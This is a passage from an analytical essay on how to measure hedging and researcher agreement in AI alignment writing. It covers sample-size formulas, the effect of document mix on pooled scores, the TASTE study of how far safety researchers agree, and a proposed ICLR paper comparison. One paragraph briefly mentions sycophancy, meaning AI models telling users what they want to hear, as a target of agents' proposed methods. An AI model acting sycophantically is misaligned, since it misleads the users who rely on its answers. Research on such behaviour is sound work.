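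But hedges aren't independent of each other, because they cluster in abstracts, limitations sections and speculation about the future. If clustering doubles the variance of the counts, each text needs about 6,900 words.

Even 6,900 words only show that two texts differ. To compare two kinds of text, someone needs enough separate documents:

documents of each kind = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

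Here *s* is the standard deviation of hedge rates among documents, and *d* is the difference to detect. With Hu and Cao's standard deviation of about 4.5, detecting a difference of 8 takes about five documents of each kind, though the formula slightly underestimates the number needed for such small samples. Detecting a difference of 3 takes about 36 of each kind. Forum essays probably vary more than journal articles, and doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of documents needed.

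### What a pooled score would measure

With enough text, someone could still get a misleading answer by combining all alignment writing into one score. Take the midpoints of the predicted ranges, and suppose experimental papers make up 50 per cent of the text, theoretical papers 10, and company reports and forum essays 20 each. The pooled rate is then

0.5 × 12 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.2 × 13 + 0.2 × 20 = 13.3 hedges per 1,000 words

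If the share of experimental papers falls to 20 per cent and that of forum essays rises to 50 per cent, the pooled hedging rate becomes 15.7 and graph area falls from 10 to about 6 per cent. The field would look softer on both measures, although nobody had changed how they write or what they believe. With the original mix, experimental authors would have to hedge 40 per cent more to produce the same rise in the pooled rate.

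The pooled rate could even move in the opposite direction from the rate in every kind of text. If authors in all four kinds cut their hedges by a tenth while the mix changed in this way, the pooled rate would still rise from 13.3 to 14.1.

There is also no obviously right way to weight different kinds of writing. Counting by words favors long reports, while counting by documents gives a short post as much weight as a paper that took a year. AI agents make the choice harder. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents wrote 1,601 "mini-papers", each describing a training method before anyone had tested it. These have abstracts and references but no results to plot or interpret. If a program collected them as alignment papers, they could outweigh everything the human researchers wrote.

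### Whether alignment researchers agree

A separate measure of agreement among researchers would help interpret any of these scores. The most direct evidence comes from *TASTE*, in which Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. They first had to find out how far human researchers agreed.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety took part in the study. A language model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Two researchers from different pairs agreed if they preferred the same one of two proposals, so guessing would give 50 per cent agreement.

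| Judgments compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% |

The 77 per cent figure describes the easier cases. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. In 50 of these pairs, another researcher had also scored both proposals, and the two researchers agreed 83 per cent of the time. To cover more of the pairs, Baig and colleagues estimated the 77 per cent figure by simulating a second judge, taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair.

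Agreement across all judgments fell from 53 to 49 per cent after discussion, a change small enough to be due to chance. The 68 per cent figure comes from only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion.

If researchers' scores follow a bell curve, the rate of agreement can be turned into a correlation between two researchers' scores:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*)/π

A correlation of 0.5 would produce 67 per cent agreement. The 53 per cent agreement before discussion corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, so at first the researchers had almost no shared view of which proposals were better.

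That probably understates how much alignment researchers agree. One AI system wrote all the proposals, and most of these comparisons were between answers to the same prompt, so the proposals may have been similar in quality. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, with 90 minutes for scoring all 15 and 60 minutes for discussing them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, though others were about how well a technique would work.

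The choice of researchers, however, probably raised agreement, because all ten do empirical work and the study recruited them through just two organisations. Including people who develop mathematical theories of agents would probably have lowered it.

The study measured opinions about which research is worth doing, and researchers could disagree about that while accepting the same published findings. Nobody gave physicists or sociologists a comparable task, so we can't tell whether 53 or 77 per cent is unusual.

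Surveys of alignment researchers have a different weakness, which is that they tend to ask for forecasts, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Two people can give the same probability for opposite reasons, or very different probabilities while agreeing about which experiments are sound. A better survey would ask every researcher about the same ten recent findings, with separate questions on whether each is true and whether it matters. Researchers in another part of machine learning would answer the same questions about ten findings from their own area.

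Agreement among AI agents would be poor evidence of consensus among researchers. Of the methods Chen and colleagues' agents proposed for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents all ran on the same model and followed the dominant literature. If agents like these wrote more of the field's papers, its vocabulary would become more concentrated, and Evans and colleagues' consensus score would rise without any researcher changing their mind.

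### Comparing papers from the same venue

It would be better to score alignment papers against other machine learning papers from the same conference and year, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a good choice. Authors who submit to it have the same page limit and the same reasons to plot results, so those can't explain a difference between the two groups. The comparison can also include rejected papers. *Style over Substance?* used 252 accepted and 252 rejected papers from ICLR 2026.

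Readers would first decide which papers are about alignment, using plain summaries so that the papers' writing style couldn't influence them. They would then pair each alignment paper with another paper that uses a similar method, such as training experiments on language models. Matching company authors with company authors would help too.

The hedge count should leave out quoted model output, which alignment papers often include, because a model's "I'm not sure" doesn't show how confident the authors are. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* left quotations in because they were rare in its material. Readers should also record whether each hedge concerns the paper's own results, earlier work or future AI systems. If alignment papers hedge more only about future systems, the cause is probably their subject rather than doubt about their findings.

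Matching also reduces the number of papers needed, if the two papers in a pair tend to have similar hedge rates:

pairs needed = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² × (1 − *ρ*) / *d*²

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the hedge rates of paired papers. With a standard deviation of 4.5 and *ρ* = 0.3, about 56 pairs would be enough to detect a difference of 2 hedges per 1,000 words. Without matching, each group would need about 80 papers.

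Using a single year removes some of the effect of AI-assisted writing, but authors in the two groups may still use different models or use them to different extents. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people advising quiz-takers hedged roughly 40 per cent more often than language models did.

Researchers could use peer reviews to measure agreement about the same papers. ICLR's reviewers score each paper's soundness, and *SoundnessBench* (2026) already uses ICLR reviews to label research proposals as more or less sound. Researchers could check whether reviewers' scores differ more for alignment papers than for their paired papers, and then whether hedging increases with reviewer disagreement among the alignment papers alone. If alignment papers had more hedges but no more disagreement, habit or subject matter would more likely explain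 the extra hedging. However, the reviewers would mostly be machine learning researchers, so their agreement might not match that of alignment specialists.

The comparison would also leave out forum essays, where researchers do much of their arguing about what the central problem is. Alignment essays on LessWrong need a separate comparison with essays published there in the same year on subjects such as economics and biology, which would remove much of the effect of the forum's habits. The count of hedges would have to include numerical probabilities and phrases such as "I think", or it would miss much of the doubt that forum authors express.
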